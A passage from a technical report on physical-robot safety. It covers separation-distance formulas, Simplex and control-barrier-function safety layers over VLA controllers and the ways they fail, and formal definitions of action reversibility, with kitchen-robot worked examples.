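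| IEC TS 62998-1 | Main subject | For sensor measurements | Supplies information to the controller | None |
| ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft | Still a draft | Still a draft; scope includes robots that need power to balance | Still a draft |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Within the operational design domain | None | Minimal risk manoeuvre, requests to operators, event data | Slow move to a better spot after a stop |
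| UN Regulation 157 | Minimum forward range | None | Self-checks, takeover request, minimal risk manoeuvre, event data | None |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation | Through the safety case | Through the safety case, if the maker relies on it | Safety management, monitoring after deployment | None as such |
| UL 4600 | Through the safety case | Through the safety case, if the maker relies on it | Through the safety case | None as such |

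## What can be proved about sensing and stopping in time

The Machinery Regulation requires a mobile robot to detect people nearby but sets no detection range. Engineers can calculate one from the robot's speed, reaction time and braking performance. They can also prove mathematically that a protective layer will keep the robot able to stop, whatever commands the AI model issues. Both results depend on assumptions about sensors, brakes and people, and most of the difficulty is in ensuring that these assumptions hold.

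### The protective separation distance

A robot that works near people without touching them has to slow down or stop before the gap between them becomes too small. The smallest acceptable gap is the protective separation distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) traces its formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 to a normative annex in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. In slightly simplified notation, the distance is

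*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

Suppose the kitchen robot drives at 1.0 m/s (*v*ᵣ), takes 0.2 seconds to react (*T*ᵣ), and then needs 0.4 seconds (*T*ₛ) and 0.2 metres (*B*) to stop. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s (*v*ₕ), which is the value that *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives for cases where nothing measures the person's speed. The terms are then:

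- *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ), the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes: 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres.
- *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ, the distance the robot travels before its brakes act: 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 metres.
- *B*, the braking distance: 0.20 metres.
- *C*, an allowance for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.
- *Z*, an allowance for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

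The first three terms add up to 1.36 metres. About 70% of this comes from the person's walking, which the robot can't control. Yang and colleagues allow 0.33 metres for *C* and *Z* together in an illustrative example, and the same allowance would bring the kitchen robot's total to 1.69 metres.

Reaction time has to include the age of the observation. If the robot acts on information that is 0.3 seconds older, both parties approach each other for 0.3 seconds longer, which adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.3 = 0.78 metres and raises the total before margins to 2.14 metres. Yang and colleagues want engineers to count the age from the moment of measurement, using timestamps from a common clock, because an estimate the software has just produced may still depend on an old image.

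This explains why a VLA should not be the only system that detects people. The last movement in a chunk may depend on an image almost 0.6 seconds old, as in the earlier π0 example. With a reaction time of 0.58 seconds, the kitchen robot would need about 2.35 metres before margins, which is more than many kitchens have between the stove and the opposite counter.

A robot with a fast conventional controller needs much less space. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 0.236 metres for the UR10e, an industrial arm, using a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds, and leaving out *C* and the error in the person's position. This figure looks too low, because it combines a speed of 5 m/s with a braking distance of 5 centimetres. Steady braking from 5 m/s to zero in 100 milliseconds takes 25 centimetres, which would make the total about 0.44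 metres, still a fraction of what a robot relying on its VLA would need.

Faster processing cannot entirely prevent a robot from acting on outdated information. Yang and colleagues compare this problem to a known software fault in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. A robot may correctly detect that a corridor is clear, then set off just as someone enters it. A second check before departure shortens the gap between checking and moving, but the surroundings keep changing while the robot moves.

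### Blind zones and speed limits

The sensors have to detect a person anywhere within the separation distance, from every direction someone could approach, even in the kitchen's worst lighting. High average coverage is not enough. If the robot's raised arm blocks a 20-degree wedge of an otherwise complete view, the sensors still cover 94% of the surrounding area, but a person can walk up to the robot undetected inside the wedge.

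Engineers often divide the floor around a fixed robot arm into three zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual scheme, in which the robot runs at full speed while a person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they reach the inner zone. A mobile robot's zones move with it, and walls, doors and furniture cut into them.

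Where the sensors cannot see far enough, the robot has to drive more slowly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) shows how the distance rule becomes a limit on the speed at which robot and person approach each other. Let *D* be the distance at which the sensors are certain to detect a person, after subtracting *C* and *Z*, and let *a* be the robot's braking, here 2.5 m/s². The stopping time is then *v*/*a* and the braking distance *v*²/(2*a*). Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives

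*v* = √((*v*ₕ + *aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*D* − *v*ₕ*T*ᵣ)) − (*v*ₕ + *aT*ᵣ).

| Certain detection distance *D* | Highest speed with 0.2 s reaction time | Highest speed with 0.5 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.48 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| 1.36 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.69 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.20 m/s | Must stand still |

Suppose a person stepping out from behind an open refrigerator door would first become visible at 1.0 metre, after subtracting margins. The robot may then pass the door at 0.69 m/s, but at only 0.17 m/s if its information is 0.3 seconds older. Missed detections have the same effect as delay. If a camera takes 20 images a second and the software misses the person in two successive images, the information is 0.1 seconds older and the separation distance grows by 0.26 metres.

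A robot cannot keep its distance from a person while handing them a glass. For such tasks the standards permit contact but limit its force. Yang and colleagues give a rough bound on the speed of contact, *F*/√(*kμ*), where *F* is the permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part and *μ* a combined mass of the body part and the arm. With illustrative values of 280 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre and 8 kilograms, the limit is 0.63 m/s. This bound covers only impacts, not other hazards such as boiling water the robot is holding.

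### A second controller that can take over

A neural network may violate these limits, so engineers often place a protective layer between the network and the motors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes one of the oldest designs, the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantees, a simple controller that engineers trust to handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update software while a system was running.

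The proof depends on the difference between not having collided yet and still being able to avoid a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to check the stricter condition, that the robot can still avoid a collision.

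A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from that state, can bring the robot to rest without hitting anything. Before each control step, the monitor calculates whether the AI model's command would leave the robot in a recoverable state. If it would, the robot carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over at once. This is safe because the previous check established that the current state is recoverable. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore always remains in one.

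The proof doesn't depend on how good the AI model's commands are. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat it when they change the main controller, which helps a company that retrains its VLA every month. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the two controllers do not need equivalent abilities. The kitchen robot's simple controller has to be able to brake and hold the glass level, but not to set a table.

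A related system, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor made a third radio call to pull up, the system rolled the wings level and put the jet into a climb, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to show that a protective layer can work without cooperation from the main controller, human or artificial.

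The simple fallback controller may itself be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that does not require proving this controller safe in advance. The controller proposes a sequence of commands, the monitor checks the sequence while the system is running, and the system keeps the last sequence that passed as a backup. A faulty proposal then reduces performance but not safety, provided the check is correct and fast enough.

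### Control barrier functions

Switching controllers at the last moment can be abrupt. The kitchen robot could approach a counter at 1 m/s until 0.2 metres remained, then brake as hard as it could and spill the water. A control barrier function, a formula whose value measures how much room the robot has left, allows a gentler correction. A safety filter uses it to adjust each command only as much as necessary.

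Consider the robot driving straight at a fixed counter. Let *d* be the distance to the counter, *v* the robot's speed and *a* its strongest braking. Since the robot needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop,

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

is the distance that would remain after a full stop. As long as *h* is not negative, the robot can still stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same function, up to scaling, for a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

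The filter allows *h* to shrink, but no faster than *αh* per second, where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The closer the robot comes to its limit, the more slowly it may use up the remaining room. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it is still at least *h*₀e^(−*αt*) after *t* seconds, so it never falls below zero.

To turn this into a command, suppose the robot brakes at a rate *b*. The distance then shrinks by *v* metres per second and the speed by *b* metres per second each second, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + *vb*/*a*. Inserting this into the condition and solving for *b* gives

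*b* ≥ *a*(1 − *αh*/*v*).

With *d* = 0.5 metres, *v* = 1 m/s, *a* = 2.5 m/s² and *α* = 2, the room left is *h* = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres. The filter therefore requires braking of at least 2.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 1 m/s². If the VLA already brakes at 1.5 m/s², the filter passes its command through unchanged. If the VLA commands a constant speed, the filter replaces that command with braking at 1 m/s², the smallest change that meets the condition.

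At this speed the filter starts to act 0.7 metres from the counter, and it requires full braking only if the robot is still moving at 1 m/s with 0.2 metres left. A larger *α* makes braking later and harder. With *α* = 10, the filter would not act until the robot was 0.3 metres from the counter. For an arm with several joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the command closest to the model's own that satisfies one such inequality for each protected part of the arm.

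Some harms, such as spilling water, have no simple formula for the distance *d*. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains a neural network to supply the barrier function. In a test with a robot arm and a bag that could spill its contents, unfiltered commands always lifted and spilled the bag, while a filter that intervened only at the last moment left the arm little useful movement along the table. Smoother correction is meant to avoid both problems. But a learned barrier weakens the proof, which guarantees at most that the robot stays within the states the network classifies as safe.

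### How the proofs fail

All these proofs assume a correct estimate of the current state. Suppose the camera overestimates the distance to the counter by 0.3 metres. When the real distance is 0.2 metres and the robot is travelling at 1 m/s, the filter calculates *h* = 0.3 metres and requires braking of 1 m/s², although only full braking could still prevent an impact. The robot hits the counter even though the filter has followed its rule exactly.

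The proofs also need a correct model of how the robot moves. Suppose water on the floor reduces its braking from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s². If a Simplex monitor hands over control 0.2 metres from the counter, the robot now hits the counter at about 0.6 m/s. In an example from Yang and colleagues, slightly slower reactions, weaker brakes and less certain sensing raise the required separation from 1.90 to 2.86 metres. A robot 2.0 metres from a person still passes the 1.90-metre check despite being 0.86 metres too close. Designers can guard against this by assuming the weakest braking they can justify, but then the robot stops earlier than it needs to on a dry floor.

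Human movement is harder to model than braking. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tests a Simplex design for vehicles that predicts other traffic by assuming each vehicle briefly keeps its speed and direction. A cook who turns round with a pan would break that assumption. The barrier function above has a similar weakness because it treats the obstacle as fixed. In the same example, if the obstacle is a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the required braking rises from 1 to 5 m/s². The brakes can deliver only half of that, so the filter has no permissible command and the proof no longer applies.

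A robot that can stop must also be able to stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually come to rest, whereas an aeroplane needs a safe circle to fly. Robots can fall between these two cases. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping partway through a physical action can create risks of its own. A robot that freezes while pouring leaves the jug tilted, and one that has to balance may fall. Gill-Lakhowal recommends tests in which a robot's permission to act is withdrawn at random points and its behaviour is compared with an approved exit plan. Such tests can reveal moments when the robot has no safe manoeuvre, but they can't show that it always has one.

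Mathematical models often treat control as continuous, which makes it easy to overlook that a real controller acts at intervals and sometimes late. If a controller sends 20 commands a second and 99% arrive on time, one is late every five seconds on average. Yang and colleagues therefore reject a 99th-percentile delay as proof that a controller meets a hard deadline. They ask for a justified limit on the worst-case delay, or an independent fallback that acts in time when the main controller does not.

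### A safety filter on a robot arm run by a VLA

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a barrier-function filter to π0.5, a successor to π0, without retraining the model. The task was to move objects without disturbing a nearby hazard, such as a bottle. At the start of each episode, one model identified the hazard, another located it, and the software fitted an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter then adjusted every command to keep these five away from the hazard's ellipsoid, while image tracking updated the hazard's position.

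In simulations with six patterns of hazard motion, including a stationary one, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The simulator counted a collision whenever the hazard shifted by more than a millimetre. The share of episodes in which the robot touched the hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The filter's calculation took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 177 for each call to the VLA, so it was not a bottleneck.

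A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the episodes were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. But there were only four tasks, and a person moved the hazard by hand. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

These are large improvements, but a filter with a complete proof would have prevented every collision. The proof assumes a fixed hazard, exact knowledge of its shape and position, a safe starting state, and continuous control with a permissible command always available. The working system relaxes these assumptions. In one set of simulations with a hazard that moved 30 centimetres, the filter reduced the collision rate from 45.99% to 22.44%. Giving it the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only to 18.43%, so better sensing would have removed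 only a small part of the remaining collisions.

The other causes probably include the unprotected elbow and upper arm, an approximate model of the arm's motion, and the lack of a term for the hazard's speed. The system also executes the VLA's original command if the filter finds no safe one, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a verified stop. Agarwal presents the results as empirical rather than guaranteed, and suggests adding safe fallback behaviour.

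The filter also made the robot less useful in some situations. In a separate benchmark with stationary hazards, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed to finish its task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% when the filter covered the whole lower arm. Many of these episodes would otherwise have ended in a collision, so the unfinished task was often the better outcome. But π0.5 does not take a correction into account until its next chunk, and it may keep directing the arm towards a path that the filter blocks.

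### When the model and the safety layer share a camera

In Agarwal's physical tests, one external camera supplied images to both the VLA and the filter. Stanford Law School's example also uses a shared view. When a pallet blocks it, the second check adds no information about whether a person is standing behind the pallet. The second check doesn't help with a wrong label either. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the model that named the hazard chose the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead.

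A shared error can also persist after the observation that caused it. Yang and colleagues describe a robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock, so its software places an obstacle farther away than it is. The planner then chooses a route that passes too close. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so no later image can correct the mistake. A collision monitor that uses the same position estimate also accepts the route.

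One solution is to add independent sensors. If two sensors each miss one person in 100 and their errors are fully independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as steam or a shared power supply, both miss the person about once in 900 cases. Yang and colleagues warn that duplicated sensors can also share faults in timing, calibration and processing. Position matters as much as the type of sensor. A camera and a laser scanner on the robot's head would both miss a person behind the pallet, but a camera on the opposite wall might detect them.

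Stanford Law School also suggests that the robot behave conservatively where something blocks its view. The robot can treat every hidden area as though a person were about to walk out of it and choose its speed accordingly, as in the refrigerator example. This slows the robot but requires no extra hardware. It works only if the robot recognises that its view is blocked, which it can do when a pallet is in plain sight but not when its camera has shifted and still delivers sharp images.

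A third option is to restrict the workspace. A counter between the robot and the cooks, or a gate that cuts the robot's drive when it opens, does not depend on the robot interpreting a camera image correctly. This is the safest choice for a robot carrying hot oil because it needs the fewest assumptions, but it also rules out much of what people want a kitchen robot to do. Where people and robots must share the floor, the best combination is probably slow driving near hidden areas and at least one sensor mounted elsewhere with its own processing.

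### Measuring what the proofs take for granted

Yang and colleagues propose several measures that would test these assumptions directly, including the age of an observation when the system acts on it, hazard-detection coverage under specified sensor failures, and the time available for a protective response. They want engineers to use these measures to decide whether an extra viewpoint prevents enough dangerous failures to justify the energy, computing, calibration and maintenance it requires.

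To measure coverage in the kitchen, testers could place a person at marked points around the robot and record which points the sensors detect. They could do this with everything working and again with the head camera covered, both at noon and in the evening. They should report a map for each condition, because a single percentage would not show the blind wedge behind the robot's arm. If the sensors detect an approaching person at 2.14 metres and the robot needs 1.36 metres to stop in time, it has 0.78 metres to spare, or 0.3 seconds at a closing speed of 2.6 m/s.

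Yang and colleagues also propose measuring the share of critical hazards for which some barrier, such as a mechanical limit or a separate safety filter, works independently of the learned model. This measure helps identify hazards for which the VLA is the only safeguard. But it can make a design look safer than it is if a filter that uses the VLA's camera is counted as independent. Yang and colleagues caution that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing, timing and integrity.

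Coverage figures are uncertain because they come from trials. The earlier calculation for deaths per mile applies here too. Testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss for each condition to show with 95% confidence that the sensors miss fewer than one person in 1,000. Trials from the same session provide less evidence because they share lighting and calibration. In an example from Yang and colleagues, 300 trials in 15 sessions are equivalent to only about 103 independent ones, so even with no misses, testers can rule out only miss rates of almost 3% or more, instead of 1% or more.

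Sensors also deteriorate after testing, for example as dust collects on a laser scanner. Yang and colleagues derive a maximum warning level, which is the acceptable limit minus both the measurement error and the most the problem could grow before someone fixes it. Suppose the acceptable limit on a robot's position error is 0.50 metres, the error grows by up to 0.02 metres a day, and maintenance can take a week. Ignoring measurement error, the warning must come by 0.36 metres. If the error can grow by 0.08 metres a day, it can increase by 0.56 metres within the week, so no warning level is early enough. At that rate, a warning at 0.26 metres is early enough if maintenance takes at most three days.

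## When an action counts as reversible

A protective layer can stop the kitchen robot, but it can't mend a glass the robot has already broken. A requirement on irreversible actions therefore needs its own test, which the robot or its designers can apply before the action. Researchers in planning, machine learning and software have proposed several tests, which differ mostly in how certain and complete the return to the earlier state must be and how much effort it can take.

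### A plan that leads back

The simplest definition comes from automated planning, the field that produced Shakey's planner STRIPS. A state is a list of facts that are true, and an action changes some of them. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if other actions can undo all its effects. Let *a*[*s*] be the state that results from action *a* in state *s*. A sequence of actions *π* is a reverse plan for *a* over a set of states *S* if, for every state *s* in *S* in which *a* is possible,

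*π*[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

If the robot moves a cup from the counter to the table, the reverse plan is to move it back. Whether the action counts as reversible depends on *S*. If *S* includes states in which the battery has charge for only one more lift, the action is not reversible, because moving the cup to the table would leave too little charge to move it back.

Actions that overwrite something fail this test in a different way. Suppose the robot switches off a hob, whatever its setting. The model no longer records whether the hob was at 3 or at 9, so no single plan can restore both settings. Faber and colleagues use the general rule that if an action changes a fact that its preconditions do not fix, no single reverse plan works from every state. The robot can still undo the action if it noted the setting beforehand.

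Requiring a reversal to restore exactly the same state works when states are lists of facts, but not in a physical setting such as a kitchen. Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on which facts the model includes. If the model records only which table the soup is on, carrying the soup away and back counts as a perfect reversal, even though the soup is now cold. A designer could make almost any action look reversible by leaving facts out. A definition for robots therefore has to name the quantities that matter and give each a tolerance, such as two centimetres for a cup's position.

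### Uncertain outcomes

A robot's actions can fail, including those meant to undo earlier ones. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) defines two grades of reversibility for actions with more than one possible outcome. An action is weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, there is some chance of returning to the state before the action. It is strongly reversible if the robot can follow a policy (a rule that selects an action for each state) that is guaranteed to return it to that state eventually. The guarantee assumes that if the robot keeps repeating an action, each of the action's possible outcomes will occur at some point.

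Med and colleagues give the example of airing a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, and no action in the model can repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. They then add a safe way to close the window once the door is shut. If the door and window were both closed at the start, airing the room is now strongly reversible, although the action itself hasn't changed.

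Loading a parcel onto a lorry is strongly reversible in their model because a failed attempt leaves the parcel where it was. But a failed grasp may knock a glass over, so whether putting down a glass is strongly reversible depends on which failures the engineers include in the model.

Checking whether an action meets these definitions can take a lot of computation. In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. They also proved that deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, which means no such method can exist. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some checks become undecidable for general templates such as "move any object to any place". A robot can't solve such problems for every action chunk. Engineers would have to analyse small models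 of common actions in advance, and the robot would check only whether the conditions of the analysis hold.

### A budget for the return

An action may be reversible in principle but only after a long and costly recovery. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore ask whether the reversal fits within a budget *k*. To find the weak budget, they take the lowest cost of a successful return from each possible outcome of the action, then choose the highest of these costs. The strong budget limits the cost of returning even if everything goes wrong on the way back. They suggest that an agent act alone if the strong budget is small, and otherwise ask a person first.

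They illustrate this with a shopping agent whose steps each cost 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart has a strong budget of 1. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12, because after delivery the agent has to return the item, search again and refill the cart. Placing an order has no finite strong budget, because refilling the cart can fail any number of times.

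Applied strictly, this rule would leave a robot unable to do much without asking. Suppose that putting a cup back takes ten seconds per attempt and works nine times in ten, and that a failed attempt leaves the cup in place. The return takes about 11 seconds on average, but it has no upper limit because any number of attempts could fail, so the robot would have to ask before moving any cup. Canonaco and colleagues do not use expected costs because their planning models contain no probabilities. For a robot with test records, a probabilistic budget makes more sense. Three attempts fit into 30 seconds, and if they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%.

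Real attempts are often not independent. A gripper that misses because its camera has shifted will probably miss again. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends that a recovery change whatever caused the failure, for example by approaching the object from another side.

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. The method found a possible return for 900 of them, including 383 with a limited worst-case cost and 506 with a guaranteed return but no limit on its cost. It classed 158 as irreversible and could not classify the other 813. These proportions depend heavily on the choice of problems, since 504 of the 506 came from a single problem.

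### Learning whether a reset will work

Planning definitions require a model of every action, which a robot with a VLA usually lacks. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. They trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return everything to the start. Before each forward action *a* in state *s*, the program checks a value that the reset policy has learned, and allows the action only if

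*Q*(*s*, *a*) > *Q*ₘᵢₙ.

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one 0, *Q* is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. When *Q* is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This resembles the Simplex architecture, but the fallback returns the system to its starting state instead of stopping it, and a learned estimate replaces the proof.

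In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut resets that needed outside help by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck, the method needed half as many of these resets as ordinary training and eventually reached the same reward.

All these experiments took place in simulation, and the method has to encounter a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that it treats all outside resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. On a real robot, sensors would have to determine whether a reset had worked, so a cracked glass would count as restored if the camera couldn't detect the crack. Later methods include a classifier for irreversible states in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) and explicit rollback in *Learning to Undo* (2025).

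### Penalising lost options

A flat ban on irreversible actions would make a kitchen robot useless. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty for such effects from the robot's reward. The penalty can be weighted so that it exceeds the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

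The penalty measures how many options the robot has lost. Let *c* be the current state, *b* a baseline state for comparison, and *R*(*b*, *x*) how easily the robot can get from *b* to another state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1. With *N* possible states, relative reachability gives the penalty

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*c*, *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over all states *x*. A simpler penalty, 1 − *R*(*c*, *b*), only measures whether the robot can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum with the first broken vase, so the robot has no reason to spare the other 99.

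Relative reachability does better, but it can still undercount repeated damage. Suppose a state records only which of 100 glasses are intact. Breaking one glass rules out the half of all states in which that glass is intact, so *d* is 0.5. Breaking a second raises *d* to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to almost 1. Breaking the other 99 therefore adds no more to *d* than breaking the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could correct this.

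The choice of baseline also affects how the robot behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, a simulated agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner could not eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot may rescue a vase, collect its reward, and then put the vase back in danger. Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step avoided both problems in these tests, which used very simple grid worlds.

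For some machines, however, doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so spilling coffee inside it would incur no penalty. A humanoid that falls over without power has the same problem, since it drops whatever it is carrying in the baseline.

### Restoration, compensation and five classes

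When nobody can restore the earlier state, a substitute may be good enough. In *Can You Undo It?*, a November proposal for AI agents that use software tools, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) distinguish restoration from compensation. Exact restoration requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the agent has the means and authority to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Compensation requires only a result that the agent's principal accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost that can be known in advance.

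| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an accepted equivalent at limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
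| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate the effect | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that assigns these classes to 536 software tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six more lenient. Sufi was the only reviewer, had helped build the registry, and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy. But it suggests that the classes leave a lot of room for interpretation. Disagreement was especially high over exact restoration, where the review kept only one of the 31 tools that the registry had placed in R1.

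Their experiments also show a problem that the three conditions do not fully cover. In all eight cases where someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit. Similarly, a robot that puts a chopping board back where it was ten minutes ago could tip the cook's freshly cut onions onto the floor. A safe reversal has to preserve what other people have done since the original action.

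### Five actions in the kitchen

Waghmare and Sufi did not test any robots. Their scheme puts all changes to physical state in R3, so moving a cup would be in the same class as changing someone's access rights. Applying the three conditions to each action separately is more useful, assuming the action goes as planned.

| Action | Record of the earlier state | Means and authority to restore it | Nobody else affected | Class |
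|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup | Yes, within sensor accuracy | Yes | Until someone needs the cup | R1 |
| Pouring water into a glass | Yes, roughly | Partly, because drops stay behind | Until someone drinks | R2 |
| Cutting bread | Yes | No | Until someone wants the whole loaf | R2 if a new loaf is acceptable |
| Bumping a person | Incomplete | No | Fails on contact | R3 if a doctor can treat the injury, otherwise R4 |
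| Handing over medicine | Yes | Only if the person gives it back | Fails at the handover | R3, then R4 once swallowed |

A record of the earlier state is usually the easiest condition to meet, since a camera can capture where a cup stood. The means to restore that state are harder to secure, because moving a robot's arm back doesn't restore the materials it handled. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cap that slips while a robot is unscrewing it from a vial. Returning the arm to its previous pose leaves the cap displaced and perhaps partly unscrewed. The condition that nobody else is affected often fails once people share the room with the robot, and a backup can't undo the effects on them.

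An action's reversibility class also depends on the tools available. Spilled water is minor if the robot has a cloth and can use it, but without a cloth, a person has to clean it up. A robot can even use up the tools it would need for recovery, for instance by wiping the counter with the last clean cloth before it pours water.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on time, because the world keeps changing after the robot stops. Water on a wooden floor may be easy to wipe up after a minute but leave a stain after an hour. The planning definitions above don't account for elapsed time, so they would treat both cases alike. People can also increase or limit the robot's options for undoing an action. A cook can unscrew a jammed lid for the robot, but the robot is not allowed to take a tablet out of someone's hand by force, even if its gripper could.

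### What a requirement could demand

As the legal instruments contain no general duty to classify actions by reversibility, a requirement would have to start from these definitions. Before an action with lasting effects, the manufacturer or the robot should be able to state:

- which quantities the action will change, and how close to their earlier values counts as restored;
- which failures are plausible, because Waghmare and Sufi classify only actions that succeed, whereas robots drop things;
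- a tested way back, or a substitute the owner has accepted, that uses the tools and permissions available at that moment;
- how likely the way back is to succeed within a given time and cost;
- when the way back closes, for example when someone starts to drink.

If one of these is missing, the robot should ask a person or first make the action safer, perhaps by putting a tray under the glass. It should run this check during planning, while a person still has time to respond. Some single movements, such as tilting a jug, also have a point of no return. An action chunk should end just before that point, so that the robot looks again before it pours.

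When an action can't be undone, the robot has to get it right the first time. For this reason, *HarnessPAI* (2026) recommends looking for errors before high-risk actions. *Physical AI* adds that a robot should verify the object's identity and the preconditions while it can still correct a mistake. For a robot delivering medicine, this means checking the person, the drug, the dose and whether it has already made the delivery. If the confirmation of a delivery is lost and the robot repeats the command after a restart, the patient may get a double dose.

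Asking people for approval also interrupts them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs of software agents and found that their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. This was slightly more than the 1,895 requests under a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. If a kitchen robot interrupted the cook this often, the cook would soon approve its requests without reading them. Budgets approved in advance, such as one loaf a day, would remove many of these requests, but they are suitable only where the worst plausible outcome is minor.

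### Harm from reversible actions

A robot can cause serious harm with an action that it can fully undo. If it tidies an asthma inhaler onto a high shelf or parks a trolley across a fire exit, it can reverse the action within seconds, but someone may need the inhaler or the exit before then. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that even a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and they do not offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

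The classes can also be too strict. Brushing against a cook's sleeve is literally irreversible, because nobody can undo the contact, yet it may matter less than misplacing an inhaler. If reversibility alone determined a robot's freedom, the robot would need permission to slice bread but not to move the inhaler. Limits on speed, force and distance should therefore apply to every action, however reversible, and a robot should need approval for any action that could seriously hurt someone, even if it could quickly undo the action.

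## Tests of whether a robot's confidence matches its success

Requiring a robot to ask before a risky action works only if the robot can estimate its chance of success. If it reports a 0.95 chance of setting a glass down safely but breaks one glass in four, a rule that makes it ask when its estimate is below 0.9 will prevent few of these breakages. Researchers test such estimates by comparing them with the outcomes of hundreds of attempts, mostly in simulation because running that many on a real robot is slow and expensive.

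### Measuring calibration

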